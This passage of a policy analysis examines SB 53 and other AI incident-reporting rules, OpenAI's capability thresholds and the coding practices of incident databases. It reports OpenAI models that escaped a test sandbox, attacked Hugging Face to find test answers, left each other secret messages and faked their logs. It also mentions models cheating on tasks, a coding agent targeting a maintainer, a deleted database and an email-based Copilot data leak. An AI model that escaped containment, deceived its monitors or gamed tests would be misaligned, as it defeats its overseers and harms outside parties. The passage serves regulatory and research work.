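Because SB 53 makes these frameworks binding, a dispute over their wording can become a legal one. The first such dispute was over which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed after OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity. In the *Preparedness Framework*'s table of thresholds, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, whenever OpenAI uses a High model internally on a large scale. But the risks column describes this danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

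Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project argued the High rating alone triggered the requirement and OpenAI had not met it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had always intended the requirement to apply to High ability combined with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI had included this interpretation in the system card released with the model.

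The critics' reading fits the safeguards column better, since that column states no condition. OpenAI's reading fits the table as a whole, because the safeguards address a danger that the table links to autonomy. OpenAI's case is weaker on the evidence about the model. It admits in the card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reports there that the model's results suggested improved long-horizon autonomy, and that US government testers had seen the model make new findings after tens of hours of work.

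OpenAI treated the cybersecurity threshold as reached because it could not rule that out, but treated the autonomy threshold as not reached because it lacked proof. If it had applied the more cautious cybersecurity rule to autonomy too, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading. It was already monitoring internal use, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

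California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It remained unresolved whether the law required the safeguards and whether the model had the autonomy in dispute.

### The "Critical" level in summer 2026

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

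In June, OpenAI said that its GPT-5.6 Sol model did not reach this level, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated it as High. OpenAI attributed the July break-in at Hugging Face to a combination of models that it had been testing with weakened refusals, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

The critics argued that the incident itself showed Critical ability. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the system had worked independently over a weekend and chained together several previously unknown exploits (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). Johnston conceded that "all severity levels" left room for doubt, since the phrase might require deeper control of a computer than this attack had shown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain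 how the threshold worked.

That doubt affects only one of the two routes. The other doesn't mention severity levels, and the models had attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. But OpenAI could reasonably dispute whether the strategy was "novel" and whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target, since the framework defines neither term. One successful attack is also weaker evidence than a series of controlled tests, especially when several models took part.

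OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold and promised a technical report. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in, and that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. By 1 September, Astra had built complete attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system in expert-led tests, and had become the first model that OpenAI designated Critical. OpenAI did not explain in either statement how it had classified the unreleased model from the break-in, or why the attack did not meet the definition.

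The dispute also left unclear what OpenAI must do when a model reaches Critical and the framework requires a halt. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls, stopped some training for two weeks and then continued smaller runs. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. The framework requires a halt only until the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, so OpenAI could argue that it complied as soon as it had written the new standards. But "halt further development" could also mean stopping all work on the model until the safeguards are in place, and OpenAI did much less than that.

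OpenAI also said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Instead, the company had to apply the existing wording while rewriting it.

### Whether acting early avoids the need to count

Defenders of capability thresholds can argue that debates about casualties are misplaced, because companies should act before anyone dies and a test of what a model can do works equally well whether the possible toll is 60 or 6,000. OpenAI makes a related point when it says that significant safeguards may be needed against harms that have never occurred.

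Astra supports this argument, because OpenAI restricted access to the model's most advanced abilities before release and strengthened its monitoring without needing a casualty figure. The company also added safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without firm evidence that the model had reached High. The near-identical wording in OpenAI's two frameworks also suggests that the exact number in a company's harm threshold makes little difference to how it tests for a danger, once it has decided to test for it.

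The harm threshold matters much more when the company decides which dangers to test for. A definition based on deaths and dollars favours weapons and cyberattacks over manipulation, and better cybersecurity benchmarks can't make up for that. Staff still have to predict casualties and losses when they choose threat models, and they usually don't publish their figures.

The Hugging Face break-in is harder to interpret. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol and rated it below Critical, and the company's capability thresholds did not prevent an attack in which the model took part. But the attack fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a threshold designed for severe harm may have worked as intended. OpenAI says later testing showed that the safeguards it used for public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the main failure was using weaker safeguards during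 internal testing, and a lower capability threshold would have helped only if it had led the company to strengthen them.

Counting harms is also the only way to find out whether a capability threshold is in the right place. Suppose investigators link ten serious cyberattacks in a year to AI models, and eight of the attacks involved models that had tested below High. Then either the threshold is too high or the tests miss something that attackers use. If nine involved models rated High, the ratings would look more informative, though investigators would also need to know how widely people used each model. A company can make this comparison only if someone has recorded harms well below its definition of severe.

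## Writing the trigger for mandatory incident reports

A reporting law's trigger describes the events that developers must report, so it largely determines what regulators hear about such harms. California's trigger did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

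Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible. If Hugging Face had missed the attack or kept quiet about it, disclosure would have depended on OpenAI.

More details came out in late August, when OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. Pho reported in Mission Local that the researchers found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident, both of which a regulator would want to know.

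### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, and the hack injured nobody.

**Tampering with or stealing a model's weights.** Without an injury, the hack would not count even if the agents had copied a model's weights.

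One trigger for a mandatory report is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the damage was far below the cut-offs of 50 people or $1 billion.

The act doesn't define "loss of control", but it is hard to think of a clearer example than a model that escapes from a sandbox and attacks a stranger, though again nobody was hurt.

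Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that leaves real room for argument. It counts only if the model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena went through these conditions in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs make deception much easier to argue, but the researchers' report came out after Snow had testified.

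KQED says the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking.

Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition the hardest to meet, because an attack that injured nobody and cost little falls far short of mass casualties. A regulator could reply that an unsupervised attack on a real company shows that a larger one is possible. The act also doesn't specify the baseline for judging whether risk has increased. The hack probably revealed a higher risk than OpenAI believed there was in June, but it revealed no increase over the danger the models already posed before anyone noticed.

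Snow's conclusion is therefore right for the first three kinds of incident and debatable for the fourth. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive or the risk has grown without an investigation, and that the purpose of a report is to start one.

SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition for whistleblowers, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage, while the definition for developers' reports does not. Gomez and colleagues quote the whistleblower definition as if it were the reporting trigger. A developer that made the same mistake would report more incidents than the law requires, but one that used the reporting definition to decide which employees are protected could break the law.

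The state has two other ways to learn about such events. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' incident reports but can choose whether to review the public's, and both kinds of report use the same definition of an incident.

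### Attempts to change the law

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds when the act passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. The threshold makes compliance hard to check, because a company that hides its reportable incidents and a company that has had none both file no reports.

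Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not done. In September, he told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. As the author of both bills and a candidate for Congress, Wiener was not a neutral judge, but SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which don't depend on an incident meeting a threshold.

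OpenAI asked for its own changes to SB 53 on 21 August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents, and set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The company defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

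This definition would cover the Hugging Face hack but perhaps not an undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Reuters linked OpenAI to that incident in early September. OpenAI's wording requires both harm and exposure of something confidential, and hijacking a website can do harm without such exposure.

Some observers suspected that the request would also hurt OpenAI's rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could protect established developers by raising costs for smaller ones, though he thought the safeguards might still be needed. OpenAI had made a similar argument to Newsom a year earlier, warning that early-stage companies often can't absorb compliance costs that large ones can.

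The suspicion is more plausible for monitoring than for reporting. OpenAI says its new safeguards took substantial engineering work and caused costly delays, but a report under SB 53 needs little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. Legislators worried about small developers could therefore broaden the reporting trigger for everyone and require continuous monitoring only from large companies.

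OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was doubtful that legislators could act in time. On 18 September, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom had ordered new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047. The state's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The November study by Singer and colleagues suggests that the gap remained.

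### Harm, deadlines and near misses in other laws

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way SB 53 does, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the hack would have raised the same doubts there. The table compares the state laws with the EU's AI Act and two federal proposals from summer 2026. The New York and EU deadlines come from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and the description of the June draft is based on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

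| Rule | Is harm required? | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, except for deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only deception that shows increased catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 72 hours in New York | As in California |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | Depends on severity under the code of practice | Not covered |
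| Great American AI Act, June draft | No | 15 days | Covered, but not deception |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | No for weight theft or loss of control | 72 hours | Covered, including deception that shows increased catastrophic risk |

The EU's definition is broader than California's in that it includes breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so a hack that exposed personal data might qualify even if it injured nobody. But Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer would first have to identify every such duty, decide what counts as a breach of each and work out how to spot one in its own data. A trigger that broad may produce few reports because developers don't know when it applies.

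The simplest change is in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which lists unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents without SB 53's requirement that somebody be hurt (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute commentary, interprets this to mean that any model's escape from its testing sandbox is reportable within 72 hours. This reading is natural, but the institute still wants Congress to define "loss of control" so that nobody can dispute it.

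The July version would also have prevented states from imposing new reporting duties. By December, Congress had not passed the bill, and Trahan had revised it to avoid overriding stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

Another House bill, proposed on 25 June, would require developers to report a model's dangerous capabilities before any incident occurs (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). This would give officials an earlier warning, but it relies on the developers' tests. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability High in June, and a report under this bill would probably have included that rating without indicating that the model might escape.

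### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether written criteria pick out the incidents they are meant to catch. They considered 27 possible criteria, taken from AI law and from fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, and kept eight:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. Existing law doesn't exclude the area, as it often does with military use.
3. The incident calls for immediate escalation because a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, someone took model weights or the developer lost control.
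4. The incident shares a root cause with others in a set period, so that assessors should judge them together.
5. The harm belongs to a recognised category and is severe or catastrophic.
6. Containing it requires international coordination.
7. It causes permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It is a near miss that reveals a weakness in other systems or countries.

The criteria work as a flowchart rather than a checklist. An incident that meets the third criterion escalates at once, even if it has caused no harm. The possible results are "escalate" for incidents that need international coordination, "alert" for those that warrant sharing information or offering help, and "discard". The team, mostly from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, then applied the criteria to ten incidents.

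| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Chinese-linked cyber-espionage using Anthropic's Claude Code; Grok's sexualised deepfakes; psychological harm among chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; websites planting Russian disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
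| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI involvement; AI target selection by the Israeli military; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The team identified four features of current rules that cause them to miss incidents. The rules require reports only after harm is confirmed, even when the danger is visible earlier, and they assess each incident separately. They use legal terms that developers can't test for, such as "breaches of fundamental rights" in the EU's rules. They also cover only distinct events, so they miss continuous harms.

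The evidence for the first feature is convincing. It comes mainly from the wording of the laws, and the Hugging Face hack later showed what a harm requirement can exclude. The ten cases are much weaker evidence that the eight criteria work. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every kind of risk and that other assessors might have judged them differently. The team also wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and decided the results, with no independent judgement of which incidents deserved escalation.

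Two of the five escalations are also hard to reconcile with the written criteria. The team escalated the deepfakes and the psychological harm for severity, although neither had reached the required level 4 on its scale, because it judged the combined harm to be worse than the scale showed. That may be sensible, but a developer following the written rule would probably have stopped at "alert", leaving three escalations and four alerts. Two of the three remaining escalations also overlap, since both include the same entry in the AI Incident Database.

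The exercise also doesn't measure how many trivial events the criteria would let through as false alarms, because none of the ten incidents was the kind of trivial event that regulators receive many reports about. Even the three discarded incidents were serious, and the criteria removed them because AI was not a confirmed cause or the use was military.

The July hack is a fairer test because the team based its work on the law as of April and could not have designed the criteria around the hack. OpenAI lost control of its models, so the third criterion calls for immediate escalation. But the team had also classified the coding agent as a case of loss of control, and that case produced only an alert, possibly because nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. Either way, two assessors could easily disagree about what "loss of control" means.

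### Triggers that need no confirmed harm

A developer may see the cause of a disaster without seeing the harm. For example, its logs might show that a model gave someone detailed help with a pathogen, but not what the person did next. A hospital might later treat the victims without knowing that AI was involved. If the law requires a report only after confirmed harm, neither the developer nor the hospital knows enough to report anything.

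Gomez and colleagues propose reporting before harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. Their model is the World Health Organization's list of diseases that countries must always report. Even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza requires notification.

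A single case works as a trigger for smallpox reports because the disease no longer circulates, so one case means something has gone badly wrong, and a laboratory can confirm the diagnosis. Theft of model weights is fairly similar, since it should be rare and a developer can often establish whether it happened. Loss of control is less similar. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt to get around a restriction counted as loss of control, minor incidents would be reported so often that the reports would be of little use for identifying serious ones.

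An always-report list for AI should therefore contain events that are rare and easy to recognise. A model entering another company's systems without permission meets both conditions better than "loss of control" does. The victim can usually confirm the entry, and nobody has to decide what the model intended.

Voluntary reporting may suit more common near misses better. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that aviation staff who promptly report a near miss almost always avoid discipline. Separate investigators with legal powers examine crashes. AI laws could adopt the same division by protecting developers from penalties based on a prompt near-miss report. The protection should not cover the underlying harm, or a company could escape liability for a serious attack by reporting it first.

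### Volume, false alarms and leaks

The main objection to triggers without a harm requirement is the number of reports they would produce. Suppose each of ten frontier developers records 400 attempts by models to get around a restriction, 20 escapes from a sandbox and one entry into another company's system each year. If each report takes an official two working days, and officials work 220 days a year, a law that covers every attempt would produce 4,000 reports a year and require about 36 officials. A law that covers only escapes would produce 200 reports and require two officials. A law that covers only entry into other companies' systems would produce ten reports, about a month's work for one official.

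Early reporting also causes false alarms, because a developer has to report before it knows what happened. False alarms matter less if the first notice is short and the developer can withdraw it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice followed by a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident. SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports.

The risk of leaks is harder to deal with. A report on the July hack would have described a software flaw that other attackers could use until somebody fixed it. SB 53 keeps reports confidential and tells officials to consider cybersecurity before they share them, but hackers can break into government systems too. The safest approach is to keep technical details out of the first notice and send them directly to whoever can fix the flaw. Other companies with the same flaw may then not hear about it in time, so the law should also let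 officials warn them.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* raises another objection. If every escape leads to a report, developers may train their models not to escape, but the training could instead teach them to escape only when nobody is watching. Either outcome would reduce the number of reports, so a falling number would not prove that models are safer. The objection is still a weak argument against requiring reports, because developers already have their own reasons to train against escapes.

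### A sample trigger

The following draft would add to SB 53's existing list rather than replace it:

> A frontier developer shall notify the Office of Emergency Services within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that either of these events has occurred, whether or not it caused harm: (a) a person or model has copied or altered a frontier model's weights without authorisation; or (b) a frontier model has got past a security control on another party's computer system without that party's permission, and nobody had instructed it to attack that system. This duty covers models in training, testing and internal use. The notice shall name the model and any affected party and shall omit technical details of unfixed flaws. Within 30 days of the notice, the developer shall submit a full report that includes how it detected and handled the event. Every three months, the developer shall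 also report how many times its frontier models left a confined environment or falsified records of their activity, and shall describe the most serious case.

The reporting period begins earlier under "reasonable grounds to believe" than under SB 53's "discovering", because a developer can't wait for its investigation to finish. The quarterly count records contained escapes without requiring an urgent notice for each one.

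The table applies this draft and three other rules to four events. In the GitHub case, which OpenAI also disclosed in July, a model left its sandbox and posted on the code-sharing site. The weight theft is hypothetical. The FRONTIER Act column assumes that an escape counts as loss of control.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version | OpenAI's proposed wording | Sample trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
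| Hugging Face hack | No, according to state officials | Yes | Yes | Notice within 72 hours |
| German website hijacked in May | No | Yes | Only if it put confidential information at risk | Notice if the agents got past a security control |
| Model leaves its sandbox and posts to GitHub | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Quarterly count |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | No | Notice within 72 hours |

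The hack clearly meets part (b) of the sample trigger. The models entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, nobody had told them to, and the rule covers internal testing. Officials would not need to decide whether the models were deceptive or how much the risk of catastrophe had grown.

The state would have learned little about the hack itself from an early notice. OpenAI knew by 21 July at the latest that its models were responsible, so the notice would have been due by 24 July, three days after the company told the public. The full report would have been more useful because it would have covered OpenAI's handling of the incident, which the outside researchers had agreed not to examine.

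The trigger could have made a bigger difference in May. If OpenAI knew then that its agents had hijacked the German website, and the agents had got past a security control to do it, the state would have received a notice weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. No reporting rule would have helped if OpenAI didn't know, because the failure was then in its monitoring.

The draft also doesn't cover the Claude Code espionage campaign, because people directed those attacks. A legislature could add criminal misuse, but hackers use AI models so often that the law would need a minimum size for those cases, which would be another cut-off.

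## Coding ambiguous cases in incident databases

OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack to California, but the hack would easily qualify for the AI Incident Database, whose editors count unauthorised access to a real system as harm. Public databases are often the only place outsiders can find events that fall below a legal threshold. What they find depends on coding rules, the written instructions for recording an event. As of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

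### What each database admits

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true. At least one source must support the event, and the harm must go beyond ordinary inconvenience. A danger that hasn't yet led to an event counts as an "issue". The database added that category in 2022, after reports that didn't meet its criteria had piled up in the review queue (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*).

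The OECD's monitor covers "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm, as well as incidents. Language models sort news stories into these classes, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. If the articles about an event point to different classes, the event is assigned the most common one. An event that injured someone could therefore be recorded as a hazard if two of its three articles appeared before anyone knew of the injury.

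AIAAIC, a third public repository, covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, so it can include a dispute over a system that uses no AI.

A fourth collection covers only AI agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events and separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where researchers showed only that an attack would work. The table applies the written rules of three of these databases to three events.

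| Event | AI Incident Database, 2026 rules | OECD definitions | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent on Replit reportedly deletes a company's live database | Incident | Incident | Realised harm |
| EchoLeak: researchers show that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data | Issue | Hazard | Demonstrated capability |
| A study finds that speech recognition makes more errors for Black speakers | Probably an issue | Arguably an incident, as a breach of rights | Excluded |

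The AI Incident Database has an incident record for the speech study, probably because editors created it under earlier rules. AIAAIC has an entry for a glitch in which Snapchat's chatbot posted a meaningless image by itself. Some users found this disturbing, but Atherton and McGregor's rules would probably exclude it as ordinary friction.

The databases also differ on near misses. The AI Incident Database counts an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but a robot detecting the problem and shutting itself down usually doesn't. This rule excludes cases where a built-in safeguard worked, but it also discards evidence of how often that safeguard was needed. Both robot events could count as hazards under the OECD's definition.

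These choices greatly affect the totals. Only 184 of the Agent Incident Registry's 487 records involve realised harm, so a database that required harm would be less than half the size. Nearly all the others are researchers' demonstrations and reports of security flaws. Only five of the 285 records of these kinds involve realised harm. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Such companies benefit if readers mistake demonstrated attacks for actual damage, but their separate label makes that mistake harder.

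### Whether AI caused the harm

Atherton and McGregor use a "but-for" test, which rules out a harm if it would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system doesn't have to be the only cause. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses a stricter definition, which requires a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. According to the AI Incident Database, some of its own incidents don't meet that definition.

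The but-for test is hard to apply to a suicide. In a case that became public in 2024, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded the harm as loss of life and the failure as a design that encouraged over-reliance. They say these codes record an association, not a cause. News reports can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot, so a rule that requires proof of causation would probably exclude the case. A rule that accepts credible allegations would include it, which is reasonable for a public record but not for imposing a penalty.

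In the Agent Incident Registry, the curators recorded the AI's role separately. The agent acted in 380 cases, the AI was the target in 69, and a person acted on the AI's output in 36. In the other two, someone only elicited a response. The curators marked the role as debatable in 113 cases.

Marking the ambiguous records makes it possible to check how much they affect the results. Among the 380 cases where the agent acted, 33% involved realised harm. Excluding the ambiguous records barely changes this figure, to 32%. But it could have been as low as 27% or as high as 42% if the curators had coded all of those records differently, so excluding them makes the result look much more certain than it is.

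### Who was harmed and how badly

Sources often don't say whether anyone was hurt. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, assumed the worst in such cases. When a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong and the user had suffered significant harm. Jiao and colleagues instead flagged incidents where serious harm was plausible but unconfirmed. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, coded only harms that a source said had happened, including those alleged in a lawsuit, and required a quotation for each.

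If coders assume the worst when harm is uncertain, they will count some incidents that never reached the threshold. If they rely only on reported harm, they will miss some that did. Flagging these cases as ambiguous is better than either approach, provided the record also gives the range of possible harm.

The type of harm can matter as much as its size. In 2025, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a loss of freedom because nobody was injured. If an officer had shot him, the same error would have counted toward a casualty threshold. A database that records only the harm that occurred would not show how close this incident came to causing a casualty, so it needs a separate field for near misses.

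Even the label "realised" can be ambiguous. Kumar and colleagues applied it to one research demonstration because it had more than 30,000 genuine downloads and was used in companies' code repositories. Another coder might reasonably have required evidence that a download had caused damage.

### One incident or several

Researchers have to find duplicate reports before they can add up harm. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidates and merged 115 of them into other records. Allmendinger and colleagues told their coders to keep records separate when in doubt, because leaving a duplicate is better than erasing an incident through a wrong merge.

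Keeping reports separate when they may describe the same incident is a sensible way to preserve the record, but it can hide an incident that exceeds a harm threshold. If two reports of 30 deaths each describe different victims of the same attack, both fall below a threshold of 50 deaths, although the attack killed 60 people. Coders should therefore link records that may belong together, so that analysts can count them separately or as one incident.

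Atherton and McGregor allow one record for a whole campaign and another for a notable event within it. This helps people find information, but anyone adding up victims must avoid counting the same people twice. The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to become a separate event, although a language model also compares new events with similar ones already in the monitor. A lawsuit filed months after a death could therefore look like a second incident, whereas the AI Incident Database's editors would add it to the original record.

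Mengesha and colleagues show that the number of entries in a database can be a poor measure of the number of people affected. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 were safety tests and three were composite stories, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold. The composite stories probably account for most of the increase in cases.

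### When the facts arrive late

Casualty figures change as victims die or investigators correct early reports. When an event is added to the OECD's monitor, a language model uses three articles to write the summary and rate the severity. If a victim dies two weeks later, the rating may never change.

The AI Incident Database's editors can revise a record, or reclassify or remove it if the evidence of AI involvement is discredited. But Atherton and McGregor make notes about later developments optional. If a record is revised in October, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the incident appeared to be above a cut-off in March. Marking a discredited incident as withdrawn would be safer than removing it.

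Dates can also be uncertain. Allmendinger and colleagues looked for the day the harm began in 1,901 incidents and found it for 1,036. For the other 865, or 46%, they used the date under which a database had listed the incident. An analyst applying a 90-day window to those incidents could put some in the wrong period.

### How often coders agree

Researchers measure inter-rater agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Both are 1 when coders agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

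Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement between two human coders on a random 150, before the coders discussed their differences. Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models, both from Anthropic. The larger, Claude Opus 5.5, coded all 9,001 incidents in their collection, including the 1,901 they later compared with companies' financial filings. The smaller, Claude Sonnet 5.5, coded a 10% sample. The ranges in the table come from three runs.

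| Coders | What they coded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, 150 incidents | Category of harm | 0.73 |
| | Type of failure | 0.67 |
| | Whether a worst case was plausible | 0.58 |
| Two Claude models, 10% sample | Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 |
| | Who provided the system | 0.86–0.92 |
| | Who was harmed | 0.76–0.83 |
| | Where the harm arose | 0.73–0.80 |
| | Who deployed the system | 0.66–0.84 |
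| One person and the larger model, 100 incidents | All labels together | 0.92 |

By a common convention, firm conclusions require an alpha above 0.80, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. None of the figures for the two people reaches 0.80. The lowest is for the worst-case flag, which is closest to the judgement needed to apply a threshold for possible harm.

Two coders can reach a kappa of 0.58 and still disagree about many of the incidents they flag. Suppose each coder flags 30 of the 150 incidents, and 20 of these are the same. They agree on 130 incidents, or 87%, and kappa is 0.58. But they agree on only half of the 40 incidents that at least one of them flagged.

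Coders can agree more closely when they have narrow categories and good information. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of an AI service into four types of cause, and a check of 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. The engineers had a detailed rulebook and were coding technical failures, which is easier than judging from news reports whether a chatbot harmed someone.

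Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figure. A second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the first reviewer's labels, and people tend to accept a label that is already there. The check could catch errors, but it couldn't measure how often two people would independently choose the same label.

The high agreement between the two Claude models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because similar models are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose two coders choose between two labels for each incident, and each coder is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of incidents, and almost 99% of the labels they agree on are correct. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every incident, but only 90% of those labels are correct.

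The two models also followed the same codebook, so they would both apply a bad rule in the same way. Two people trained together also have this problem, though probably less. The comparison with a human coder is better evidence, but it involved one person and 100 incidents, and a single figure for all the labels could hide poor agreement on one of them. Using models from different developers would be a stronger check, as would having several people code the ambiguous cases without seeing the models' answers.

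### A coding procedure

Conflict researchers have long had to work with doubtful cases and uncertain death tolls. Sambanis kept his 20 ambiguous wars in the list and flagged them, so other researchers can repeat an analysis without them. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program publishes low, best and high estimates of deaths. An incident database can combine both practices:

1. Write the rules before coding. Ask separately whether the event happened, whether AI was involved, whether it contributed to the harm and how many people were hurt. Say what evidence each answer needs, and enter "unknown" when the sources are silent.
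2. Have two people code each incident independently. If there are too many, double-code every incident that could plausibly exceed the cut-off and a random sample of the rest. Publish the agreement for each field as it stood before the coders discussed their answers.
3. Give each field its own confidence flag, since a death toll can be certain when the AI's role isn't. Keep both original codes if the coders can't agree.
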